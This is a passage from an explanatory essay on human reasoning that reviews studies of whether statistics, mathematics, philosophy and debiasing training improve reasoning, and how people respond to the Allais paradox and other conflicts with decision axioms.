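| Market selection | 3 to 5 seconds to sell a lot of flowers at a Dutch auction | Rational traders profit by copying irrational ones |
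| Cultural evolution | 10,000 to 20,000 years for the oldest language family | Customs outlast the conditions that they suited |
| Genetic evolution | 2,000 to 20,000 years for the gene that lets adults digest milk | The population has too little variation to select from |

A person who tried to decide rationally how long to think about each decision would first have to decide how long to think about that, and so on. Bhui and colleagues conclude, much as Cherniak did, that some part of the system must be inflexible. Evolution, development or culture can set that part for the faster processes, which can't set it themselves. Each of these slower processes can also provide a prior, or a habit of attending to some things and ignoring others.

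Ignoring things can be an advantage. Bhui and colleagues give a small model of an agent that predicts an outcome from many features, the second of which has half the influence of the first, the third a third of it, and so on. If the agent uses only the first k features and has n past observations, its average squared error is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2 k}{n} + \frac{1}{k} + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the randomness that nobody can predict. The first term is the error from estimating k influences with limited data, and the second is the error from leaving features out. With $\sigma^2$ equal to 1 and 100 observations, an agent that uses 10 features has an error of 1.20, and one that uses 50 has an error of 1.52. With 10,000 observations the best number of features rises to 100. An infant with narrow attention may therefore learn better than one that tries to take in everything,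 so long as its attention falls on features that matter and widens with experience.

Evolution and childhood can also fix traits that are wrong for the world in which a person ends up. In their first year, infants lose some of their sensitivity to the sounds of foreign languages, which helps them with the language around them but makes the sounds of a new language harder to distinguish if they emigrate later. Children from hostile homes become quick to detect threats and stay that way long after moving to a different household. People also fall into a milder version of AIXI's trap. After a bad first experience, someone may avoid an option for good and never learn that it was usually fine. Psychologists call this the *hot stove effect*. Unlike AIXI with a dogmatic prior, a person who has learned about the effect can decide to try the option again.

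## Does learning mathematics, statistics or philosophy make people reason better?

Knowing about the hot stove effect helps a person only if she thinks of it when an option disappoints her. Teachers have often promised broader benefits from their subjects. Plato believed that training in arithmetic made even dull people quicker in other subjects. Psychologists use the term *formal discipline* for the theory that studying an abstract subject improves reasoning about everything else.

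In 1982 the *New York Times* printed an article recommending Latin and Greek for all high school students, because those who had studied them scored 100 points higher on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), use the article as an example of *selection*. Clever students are more likely to choose Latin, and schools that offer it tend to have higher standards, so these students might have scored just as well without it.

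The other difficulty is *transfer*, using what one learned on one kind of problem to solve another kind. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found very little transfer. People who practised crossing out certain letters in a text hardly improved at crossing out parts of speech, and people who practised judging the areas of some rectangles hardly improved with rectangles of another size and shape. He concluded that the mind has "thousands of particular independent capacities". In 1924 he measured how much a year of studying various school subjects raised scores on an intelligence test, and the gains from arithmetic, geometry and algebra were barely above zero.

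If Thorndike was right, what the statistics student learned about medical tests won't help her with burglar alarms. People would then resemble the ideal agent in one way, because they would learn a lot about particular subjects but very little about how to reason.

### Twenty-five minutes on the law of large numbers

Most psychologists still agreed with Thorndike when Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested whether people could learn a rule and use it on unrelated subjects. They chose the *law of large numbers*, according to which a larger random sample is likely to resemble the whole population more closely. In one problem, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. A good answer is that the traveller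 has seen far fewer plays than the old man.

Fong and colleagues randomly assigned 347 adults and high school students from the New Jersey suburbs, in small groups, to different amounts of training. Some read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw red and blue gumballs from an urn. Others read three everyday problems with worked solutions. Those given the most training did both, which took about 25 minutes. Everyone then wrote answers to problems like Keith's. A coder who didn't know which training each person had received judged whether the answers used a statistical idea and whether they used it well.

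| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Good statistical answers, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 23% |
| One sentence stating the law | 44% | 25% |
| The rule, with gumballs | 56% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 35% |
| The rule and the examples | 64% | 46% |

(The last column multiplies two proportions from the original results, the share of answers that were statistical and the share of those that were good.) The full training doubled the share of good answers, while reading a single sentence made almost no difference. The trained groups' test booklets also included a hint that the law might be useful, but if people had merely been trying to please the experimenter, the single sentence should have helped too.

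The worked examples were all about objectively measurable things, such as sporting results, but they helped just as much on problems about lotteries and matters of taste, such as which college a student would enjoy. In a further experiment with 166 undergraduates, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples. Untrained students gave statistical answers 53% of the time, and trained students did so between 72% and 81% of the time. No group did especially well on the subject it had practised.

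Training can also make people overuse a rule. On seven of the problems, it was a mistake to complain that the sample was too small. Training made no real difference to how often people made this mistake on four of those problems, but it raised the rate from about 10% to about 16% on the other three.

But everyone took the test straight after the lesson. In Fong and Nisbett's 1991 follow-up, people trained on one subject did equally well on another when tested immediately. After two weeks, their scores on the untrained subject had fallen, though they were still higher than those of people with no training. Fong and colleagues had also chosen problems that some people solve without training. They acknowledged that a short lesson might not help with the harder problems that have made people's statistical reasoning look so poor, which almost nobody solves unaided.

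Fong and colleagues avoided both the fresh memory and the hint by testing students in a telephone survey. They picked 193 men from an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan and called half of them in the first week of term and half in the last. The caller claimed to be surveying opinions about sport. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A player who wins the award has probably had a lucky year as well as talent, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Most people instead suggest that the player gets complacent. Of the students called at the start of term, 16% gave a statistical explanation, compared with 37% of those called at the end. On a similar question about batting averages, the figure rose from 50% to 70%.

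The course had no effect on two other questions, and Fong and colleagues couldn't explain why. One asked whether the better of two squash players should prefer a tie-breaker of one point or five. She should prefer five, because luck matters less over more points. The study also had no comparison group of students who had spent the term on another subject. Still, the students had no reason to connect the call with their course, and selection is unlikely to explain the results because both halves came from the same class list. At the end of the term, nearly two thirds of the students still missed the statistical explanation of the rookie's decline.

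### Two years of psychology, medicine, law or chemistry

Graduate students practise their field's way of thinking for years, so it has more chance to affect how they reason outside it. Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students at the University of Michigan when they arrived, and two years later retested 24 in psychology, 87 in medicine, 77 in law and 18 in chemistry. Comparing students with their own earlier scores removes the simplest kind of selection effect, because students who were already clever when they arrived were clever at both tests.

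Many of the problems were about everyday life. In one, a mayor boasts that crime has fallen by 12% since he appointed an unpopular police chief, and the student has to pick the fact that would most weaken his claim. The answer is that crime fell by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size.

The psychology students became much better at problems like this and at statistical ones. The reported test statistics imply that they improved by about 1.1 standard deviations of the individual students' changes, and the medical students by about 0.3. The law and chemistry students did not reliably improve. All four groups improved slightly in verbal reasoning, by similar amounts, so the psychology students hadn't simply become better at tests.

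Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles, with separate groups of first-year and third-year students. Students in the social branches of psychology, such as clinical and developmental psychology, scored 40.5% in their first year and 64.2% in their third. Chemistry students scored 29.0% and 33.8%. Students in the biological and experimental branches of psychology had, if anything, lower scores in their third year. The groups were small (17 first-years and 15 third-years in the social branches), but the pattern fits Lehman and colleagues' explanation that social psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain evidence about people, whereas chemists in their first years mostly study causes that always have the same effect.

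Selection could still matter, because people who choose psychology may be readier to pick up this kind of reasoning than people who choose chemistry, and might have improved in any course that taught it. Nearly half of the Michigan chemistry students had left by the second test, so the finding that chemistry does not improve this reasoning is based on only 18 people.

Lehman and colleagues count an answer as correct when experts overwhelmingly endorse it, so a critic might add that the students had only learned to agree with statisticians. Lehman and colleagues reply that people who give these answers also tend to do better on uncontroversial problems about randomising devices and on tests of general ability. That is some reason to call the change an improvement, but the reply relies on the same experts' view of what good reasoning is.

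### Does mathematics make people more logical?

In 1986 Patricia Cheng and three colleagues found that a whole university course in logic did not make students significantly better at the selection task, the puzzle about which cards to turn over. A short lesson about obligations did help. For example, if people who enter a country must have a vaccination, an official needs to check the people who are entering and the people without the vaccination. This problem has the same logical form as the card puzzle, but the answer is much easier to see.

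Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, studied whether learning mathematics improves reasoning more than learning logic does. Pupils in England can drop mathematics at 16, so they compared 44 pupils who kept it with 38 who took English literature instead, testing both groups at the start and end of the year. Nobody taught the mathematics pupils any logic, and only one of 929 questions in recent exams for the course contained an "if ... then" sentence.

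Each of the 32 test items gave a rule, such as "if a card has a T, it also has a 7", and one further fact. The pupils had to say whether a conclusion followed. The last column shows, in standard deviations, how much more or less often the mathematics pupils accepted each type of conclusion after a year.

| Fact about the card | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
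| It has a T | It has a 7 (*modus ponens*) | Yes | +0.41 |
| It has no T | It has no 7 (*denial of the antecedent*) | No | −0.61 |
| It has a 7 | It has a T (*affirmation of the consequent*) | No | −0.47 |
| It has no 7 | It has no T (*modus tollens*) | Yes | −0.45 |

The literature pupils did not change significantly on any of them.

The mathematics pupils became more logical on the first three types and less logical on the fourth. If a card with a T must have a 7, then a card without a 7 can't have a T, but the pupils accepted this inference less often after a year of mathematics than before. Overall, their answers moved 0.49 standard deviations closer to the logician's, but 0.88 closer to a different pattern that psychologists call the *defective conditional*. Someone who follows this pattern treats the rule as irrelevant unless the card has a T, and so accepts only *modus ponens*.

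Attridge and Inglis think this comes from the work pupils do at that age. To solve an equation, a pupil assumes it is true and works forward to what follows. She rarely has to reason backwards from a false conclusion until she learns proof by contradiction, which the course did not include.

Some psychologists regard the defective pattern as a sign of sophistication. On their account, able reasoners judge "if T then 7" by the conditional probability of a 7 given a T, the quantity a Bayesian agent uses when it updates. But an ideal Bayesian agent would also accept *modus tollens*. If a 7 is certain given a T, then a card with a T and no 7 has probability zero, so learning that there is no 7 rules out the T. In becoming less likely to accept this inference, the pupils moved away from the ideal agent by the standards of both logic and probability.

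The mathematics pupils began the year with higher scores on a test of abstract reasoning and on the *Cognitive Reflection Test*, whose questions tempt people into quick wrong answers. The effect remained after adjusting for these scores and for earlier exam results. The pupils' gains on the two tests didn't explain it either, which suggests that they had picked up a particular habit rather than become cleverer in general. But Attridge and Inglis point out that these pupils had chosen mathematics, and that forcing everyone to study it might not have the same result.

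Larger differences appear when researchers compare people with different amounts of mathematical training. Inglis and Adrian Simpson found that 13% of first-year mathematics students at a leading British university solved the selection task, compared with 4% of arts students. In *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, Cresswell and Speelman (2020) gave well-known reasoning puzzles to five groups in Australia, from first-years with weak school mathematics to research academics. Groups with more training generally solved more puzzles. However, exams also select who continues in mathematics, and a comparison made at one point in time can't separate the effect of training from the effect of that selection.

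### Philosophy students and professional philosophers

Philosophy is a good test of whether a subject can teach reasoning, because its students spend much of their time analysing arguments. *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, a 2024 review by Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez, found that philosophers reason better and are more reflective and open-minded than other people, but did not find good evidence that studying philosophy was the cause. Students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general population on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test.

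A year later, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) had much better data. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* used surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, of whom 4,843 majored in philosophy. Students took the surveys at the start of their first year and the end of their last. There was clear selection into the major, as a student who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy.

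To allow for this, Prinzing and Vazquez compared philosophy majors with other students who had started college with the same scores. Those scores should already reflect the effects of a student's school, family income and parents' education. Daily Nous' *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers* quotes results showing that philosophy majors still scored higher than others on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for entry to graduate school, and on the LSAT, a test for entry to law school that is mainly about logic. They scored no higher on the mathematical part of the GRE. This makes it less likely that a general advantage in ability or ambition explains the results, because such an advantage should have raised their mathematics scores too.

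The comparison does not completely remove the effect of selection, because the SAT measures ability with some error, and adjusting for an imperfect measure removes only part of a difference. Suppose the philosophy students began half a standard deviation ahead in verbal ability, and one tenth of the variation in SAT scores is noise. After the adjustment, they would still appear about 0.05 standard deviations ahead, even if they had learned nothing. With a sample this large, a gap of that size could easily be statistically significant. Some influences also continue after the first year. For example, a student who plans to study law may choose philosophy and spend months preparing for the LSAT.

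Philosophy majors also scored higher than other majors on a questionnaire about habits of mind. On one item, students report how often in the past year they supported their opinions with a logical argument. A philosophy student has to do that to pass her courses, so she could truthfully answer "frequently" even if she thinks no differently outside them.

Prinzing and Vazquez's *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* mentions, in a footnote, only one other study that tried to isolate the effect of philosophy in a comparable way. Farieta and Delprato matched trainee teachers with and without philosophical training and found that the training seemed to improve their analysis of written arguments. Prinzing and Vazquez's work is probably the best evidence so far that philosophy improves some kinds of reasoning, though the American Philosophical Association, which advertises philosophy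 majors' test scores, gave them a grant for it. In a 2025 article of the same title for a general audience, they add that their measures can't show whether graduates use these abilities for truth and justice or for personal gain.

Experiments on professional philosophers are less encouraging. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral problems to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, and to academics in other fields and people outside universities. In one pair of problems, a runaway railway vehicle will kill five people. Someone can save them in one version by diverting it to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing a man into its path. People who consider the pushing first tend to judge the diversion more harshly. The order affected philosophers about as much as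 everyone else, and even affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

This clearly departs from the ideal agent. A Bayesian agent that receives two pieces of evidence ends up with the same probabilities whichever came first. The philosophers had all read the same cases by the time they endorsed or rejected a principle, so the order would not have affected an ideal agent's answers.

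In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested philosophers and other academics on a well-known problem about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain programme when the options are described this way. When the same options are described as 400 people certainly dying or a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, most choose the gamble. Such *framing effects* were no smaller among philosophers than among other academics. Making people pause and consider other ways of describing the case didn't help. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue, or who already knew about framing effects, did no better.

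Selection can't explain this result, because philosophers start out more reflective than most people and then have years of training, and both should have helped them. The comparison was with other academics, so it is possible that every kind of higher education reduces these effects a little. The result is also consistent with the students' LSAT scores, because the LSAT mostly tests whether someone can work out what follows from given statements. In the moral problems, people have to decide what to believe in the first place, and training in argument may do little to make those decisions more stable.

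### Does schooling make people choose more consistently?

Economists can deal with selection more thoroughly, because lotteries and changes in the law sometimes give one group more schooling than another. In *The Role of Education Interventions in Improving Economic Rationality* (2018), Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues described a programme in Malawi that gave a year of financial support to randomly chosen girls at secondary school. These girls missed less school, dropped out less often and did better in an exam than those who were not chosen.

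Four years later, Kim and colleagues had the young women divide a budget between alternatives in a series of choices. They measured how closely the choices fitted a single stable set of preferences, as in the experiment with children choosing juice and chips. The women who had received support were more consistent, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for changes in the women's cognitive skills and personality.

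Because the support was assigned at random, selection is not a serious problem here. It's less clear what produced the effect. The programme gave the girls money as well as more time at school, and nobody at school had taught them the axioms of consumer choice. They may have learned to attend to prices and quantities, or just to take an unfamiliar task seriously.

In *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* (2019), James Banks, Leandro Carvalho and Francisco Perez-Arce found no such benefit in England. In 1972 the government raised the school leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born from September 1957 onwards. Those born in August and those born in September should otherwise be alike, so any sudden difference between them is probably due to the law. About 2,700 people born on either side of the date made 25 choices between risky investments, with real money at stake. The change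 had increased the schooling, qualifications and incomes of those it affected, but made no detectable difference to the quality of their decisions.

The two results may both be right. The English participants were well into middle age, and four decades of handling money could have erased an early advantage. The extra year in England also went to teenagers who would rather have left school, whereas the Malawian programme helped girls who might have wanted to stay. What students gain from a year of school varies, and neither experiment supports a general claim that schooling makes people more consistent.

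### Training people to avoid particular errors

Another approach is to teach people about specific errors. Carey Morewedge and colleagues tried this in two experiments, reported in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). Participants either watched a video about a few common biases or played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The biases included *confirmation bias*, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks, and *anchoring*, where an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates towards it. Immediately afterwards, the games had reduced measured bias by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the games and 19% for the videos. People also improved on kinds of problem that the training hadn't included.

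The tests still resembled the training, and participants knew that somebody was studying their judgement. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge removed that cue in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave the confirmation-bias game to 290 graduate students in professional programmes. As part of their courses, the students also worked on a business case, based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, about whether to enter a car race despite a risk of engine failure. The obvious reading of the data favoured the wrong choice. Some students played the game before the case and others after it, depending on the timetable. Those who had already played chose the wrong option less often, although nobody had told them that the two were connected. Because the order was not randomised, the groups may have differed in other ways. The case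 was also a course exercise rather than a real decision.

An advantage of studying forecasting is that predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues reported on a training module they tested in a four-year series of tournaments, in which volunteers gave probabilities for political events. The training took less than an hour and included advice to look for comparison classes. This means asking how often similar events happen, as the statistics student had to learn to do with diseases.

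The tournaments used the *Brier score*, which measures the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. In its simplest form, if a forecaster gives an event the probability p, her score is

$$(1-p)^2 \text{ if it happens}, \qquad p^2 \text{ if it does not}$$

Lower scores are better, and training improved average scores by 6% to 11% over those of the untrained forecasters. For comparison, a forecaster who is 72% sure of each answer and right 72% of the time has an average score of 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. A 10% improvement would bring it to 0.18, the score of someone who is 76% sure and right 76% of the time. This gain is small, but it came from less than an hour of training and appeared on questions about many different countries and events. However, the volunteers were keen enough to enter a forecasting tournament, so they might have been unusually willing to follow the advice.

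### Chess, music and general ability

These successes seem at first to conflict with Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's findings on *far transfer*, the use of a skill in a domain very different from the one where a person learned it. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) combined the results of studies that taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory, to improve their school results and general cognitive ability. The children improved somewhat on average, but the improvement was smaller in better experiments. In particular, it was smaller when the comparison group also did something new and interesting, which suggests that much of the gain came from excitement and expectations. In 2019, Sala, Gobet and several colleagues combined the findings of many earlier meta-analyses of cognitive training. After correcting for such placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish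 positive results, they estimated far transfer at zero.

Most of what a chess player knows is about chess, such as which positions are dangerous and how to exploit a weak pawn. Chess could help a child with fractions only by strengthening some general mental capacity, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. The law of large numbers, by contrast, applies equally to slot machines and restaurants, so a person who learns it in a statistics lesson can use it on both without becoming more intelligent. In that sense, Sala and Gobet's results are compatible with those of Fong and colleagues. The results for the psychology students at Michigan also fit this explanation, since the students improved far more at weighing evidence than at verbal reasoning.

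Some evidence suggests that education can improve general ability. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. They used changes in school leaving ages, among other methods, to separate the effect of education from selection. Each extra year of education raised intelligence test scores by about one to five points. Part of the gain may be skill at tasks common to schools and intelligence tests. Still, a year of varied schooling teaches a child many separate things, and their combined effect could well be broad even if learning chess alone improves only chess.

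### Knowing a rule and noticing when it applies

Fong and colleagues also found that transfer tends to fail when the role of chance is less obvious. Across all levels of training, people gave a statistical answer to 75% of the problems with an obvious element of chance, such as slot machines, 48% of those about things like sport, and only 33% of those about personal tastes and impressions. When they did think statistically, they did it about equally well on every subject, so the difficulty was mostly in noticing that the rule applied.

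A separate experiment made this clearer. Fong and colleagues described a businesswoman who often returns to restaurants where her first meal was superb, and is usually disappointed. Most people blame the chef or her expectations. The statistical explanation is that her first meal was partly luck and, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* says of a similar customer, "there's no place to go but down". Only 5% of students without statistical training thought of this, compared with about 80% of scientists at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates. In another version, a businessman in Japan couldn't read the menu and chose his meals by dropping a pencil on it. Half of the untrained students now gave a statistical answer. The pencil had prompted them to think about chance, but their explanations were no better than those of the few who had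 thought of it unprompted. Only the people with more training gave better explanations. (They may also have been cleverer, of course, or have eaten in better restaurants.)

The most general skills in these studies are simple rules that apply to many subjects: distrust small samples, expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, ask what would have happened anyway, and look up how common something is. In randomised experiments, people given short lessons in such rules applied them to new problems, and some of the benefit lasted for weeks or months. Formal logic arguably applies more widely, but people seem to find it much harder to use outside a familiar setting, and a year of mathematics taught pupils only part of it. Studying philosophy probably improves people's ability to follow arguments, but it doesn't stop the wording of a question from affecting their answers. The evidence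 that schooling makes choices more consistent is mixed, and skill at chess doesn't carry over to other tasks.

A rule of inference can apply to many subjects, but people notice when to use it mostly in the subjects they have practised. An ideal agent doesn't have this difficulty, because it applies the same rule to everything it observes. A statistics student who has learned to allow for base rates in exercises about patients may not think to do so when her burglar alarm goes off, with no table of error rates to remind her. Since the benefit on unpractised subjects fades within weeks, her teacher would probably help her more by adding exercises about alarms and spam filters than by setting ten more about patients.

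## When people see that their preferences conflict, can reasoning put them right?

The teacher could show the statistics student that 90% was wrong by having her count patients, but nobody can check a preference this way. Someone who discovers that her preferences conflict has to decide which to give up, or put up with the conflict. An ideal agent never faces that decision, because its preferences satisfy the axioms from the start.

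The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known conflict of this kind. Suppose someone offers you a choice between

- $1 million for certain, and
- an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

On another occasion, the choice is between

- an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Both decisions seem sensible. Even a 1% risk of getting nothing is unattractive when you could be sure of a fortune, but chances of 10% and 11% feel nearly the same, so you may as well try for the larger prize.

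But nobody who maximises expected utility could make both choices. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who takes the certain million must have

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Someone who prefers the 10% chance of $5 million must have

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

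and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1)$$

This is the opposite of what the certain million required. Either choice is fine by itself, but if winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $1 million a utility of 1, taking the certain million requires valuing $5 million at less than 1.1, and taking the 10% chance requires valuing it at more than 1.1.

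### Savage changes his mind

Allais put a version of these choices to Savage over lunch at a symposium in Paris in May 1952, where Savage was presenting his axioms. Savage chose as most people do and so contradicted his own theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how he then talked himself out of it. Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets. With the prizes above, it looks like this:

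| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 10% chance of $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, your choice makes no difference on either occasion. If it is between 1 and 11, both occasions offer the same choice between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Savage found that he preferred the certain sum, so he kept his first choice and reversed his second, though he admitted that his original preference still attracted him.

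Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio raises the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling. Then the man reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Savage thought that such a man would realise he had made an error.

Allais denied that his choices revealed an error. His defenders can say that what happens with the other tickets matters. Someone who turns down a guaranteed $1 million and then draws ticket 1 knows she gave up a fortune. If she had taken the 10% chance of $5 million, she would have expected to win nothing, and drawing the same ticket would hurt less. A follower of Savage can reply that "nothing" and "nothing, after giving up a guaranteed million" are then different outcomes with different utilities, so her choices never violated the axioms. But this reply makes the axioms much weaker,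 because if any feeling can count as part of an outcome, almost any set of choices can satisfy them.

### Showing people their own conflicts

Savage had a theory to defend, so his change of mind is weak evidence of how other people would respond. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives a series of choices designed to tempt them to violate the axioms. He then discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, group his study with others in which people often changed their choices to fit the axioms. But an executive talking to the researcher behind the test may find it hard to insist that his first answer was right.

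In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested arguments for both sides on 29 participants. The 17 who made the usual choices in Allais's problem read Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional "Dr S", while the other 12 read a case for the usual choices by a fictional "Dr A". Everyone could then choose again. Most people in both groups kept their original choices. Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive than Dr S's, but with so few participants, a couple of people deciding differently could have reversed that comparison.

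The economist Itzhak Gilboa later proposed that behaviour is rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after someone has shown her the analysis. By this standard, anyone who keeps Allais's choices after understanding Dr S is rational. Savage would presumably have objected, since he thought of his principle as something like a rule of logic, which holds even if someone rejects it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that have tried to find out whether people's violations are mistakes or intentional.

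Nielsen and Rehbeck ran the most elaborate of these experiments. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw several axioms as pictures, with coloured circles in place of particular gambles. For each axiom, they decided whether to have it applied to their choices. For instance, someone who accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically receive A in a choice between A and C, while someone who declined it would make that choice herself. Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time.

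They then chose among real gambles with prizes of up to $30. Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed each participant every case in which her choices conflicted with an axiom she had accepted. She could change her choices, give up the axiom, do both or leave things as they were. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

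The results varied widely between axioms. People changed their gambles in 66% of conflicts with transitivity, and in 79% of conflicts with the rule that someone who chooses A over B once should do so every time. They changed their gambles in only 34% of conflicts with independence, the axiom at stake in Allais's choices, and left 47% of those conflicts unresolved.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) found people more willing to revise their choices. The researchers asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary investments for retirement. Some questions presented the same gamble in two ways, for example in two stages and as a single gamble with the same overall chances. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. She could then change one answer, both or neither.

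Of the 596 students, 237 returned two to four weeks later and repeated the exercise. These students committed 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies in their first answers and 8.4% in their last. For circular choices, the rate fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues had also broken independence down into six simpler axioms, which may explain why their students found the conflicts easier to understand than Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants.

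### Conviction or compliance?

Someone who changes her answer after a researcher compares it with a rule may have seen that she was wrong, or she may just not want to look foolish. To test for this, Benjamin and colleagues also invited students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. The students revised only 1.9% of those pairs, compared with 46.0% of the pairs that conflicted, so they weren't changing answers merely because someone had asked. But students whose answers already agree have nothing to be embarrassed about, so we can't use this comparison to work out how many of the revisions to conflicting pairs came from persuasion and how many from pressure. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that any method of explaining a conflict to people puts some pressure on them.

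One of their results is hard to explain by pressure alone. The students became no more consistent on one of the six axioms, which says that outcomes that might have happened but didn't should make no difference to a choice. If they were only trying to please the researchers, they would presumably have conformed to this axiom too. Allais's defenders disagree with Savage on a similar point, since they think it matters whether the person who wins nothing could have had a million for certain.

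Nielsen and Rehbeck used a different check, offering participants both each axiom and its opposite, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Participants accepted the opposite rules only about a tenth of the time. When their choices between gambles conflicted with an opposite rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases and gave up the rule in 35%. They were far more likely to change their choices to fit the genuine axioms. So on the whole, people could tell good rules from bad ones and didn't just follow whichever rule they were shown.

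The check is much less reassuring for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people. The table gives the percentage of conflicts people resolved in each way. In the remaining cases, they made changes that still left a conflict.

| Rule and setting | Changed the gambles to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% |
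| Its opposite, laboratory | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Online participants treated independence and its opposite almost identically. Far fewer people had accepted the opposite rule (25%, compared with 75% for independence), and they tended to understand the instructions less well, so the two rows partly describe different people. Still, people resolved a third of their conflicts with a deliberately bad rule by obeying it, so the fact that they did the same with independence is poor evidence that they find independence convincing.

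Less reflective participants were more likely to change their gambles to satisfy the independence axiom. Those with below-average scores on a longer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test changed their gambles in 36% of conflicts and gave up the axiom in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for those with above-average scores. People who changed their gambles also made their first click sooner than those who gave up the axiom, after an average of 28 seconds compared with 41. They may have strongly preferred the axiom, or trusted the rule more than themselves. One participant wrote that she had found the choices that broke the rule hardest, and that she switched them all to follow it.

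People could also leave a conflict unresolved without agreeing with Allais. Participants left 49% of their violations of *stochastic dominance* unresolved. This axiom forbids choosing a gamble when another gives at least as good a chance of beating every possible sum. Hardly anyone would defend choosing the worse gamble, and 90% of participants had accepted the axiom. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts, people left 33% of their first ones unresolved and 65% of their last, so some were probably tired. Others may not have understood the explanation.

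People seem to accept that their preferences shouldn't be circular and that they should give the same answer to the same question. The evidence that they accept independence is weak. Many accept it in the abstract, but when it conflicts with choices they like, they are about as likely to ignore the conflict as to resolve it.

### Broome on rationality and reasoning

Suppose someone does accept independence and sees that her choices violate it. Economists who want to teach the axioms usually assume that she can then reason her way to satisfying them. The philosopher John Broome questioned this assumption in his 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*.

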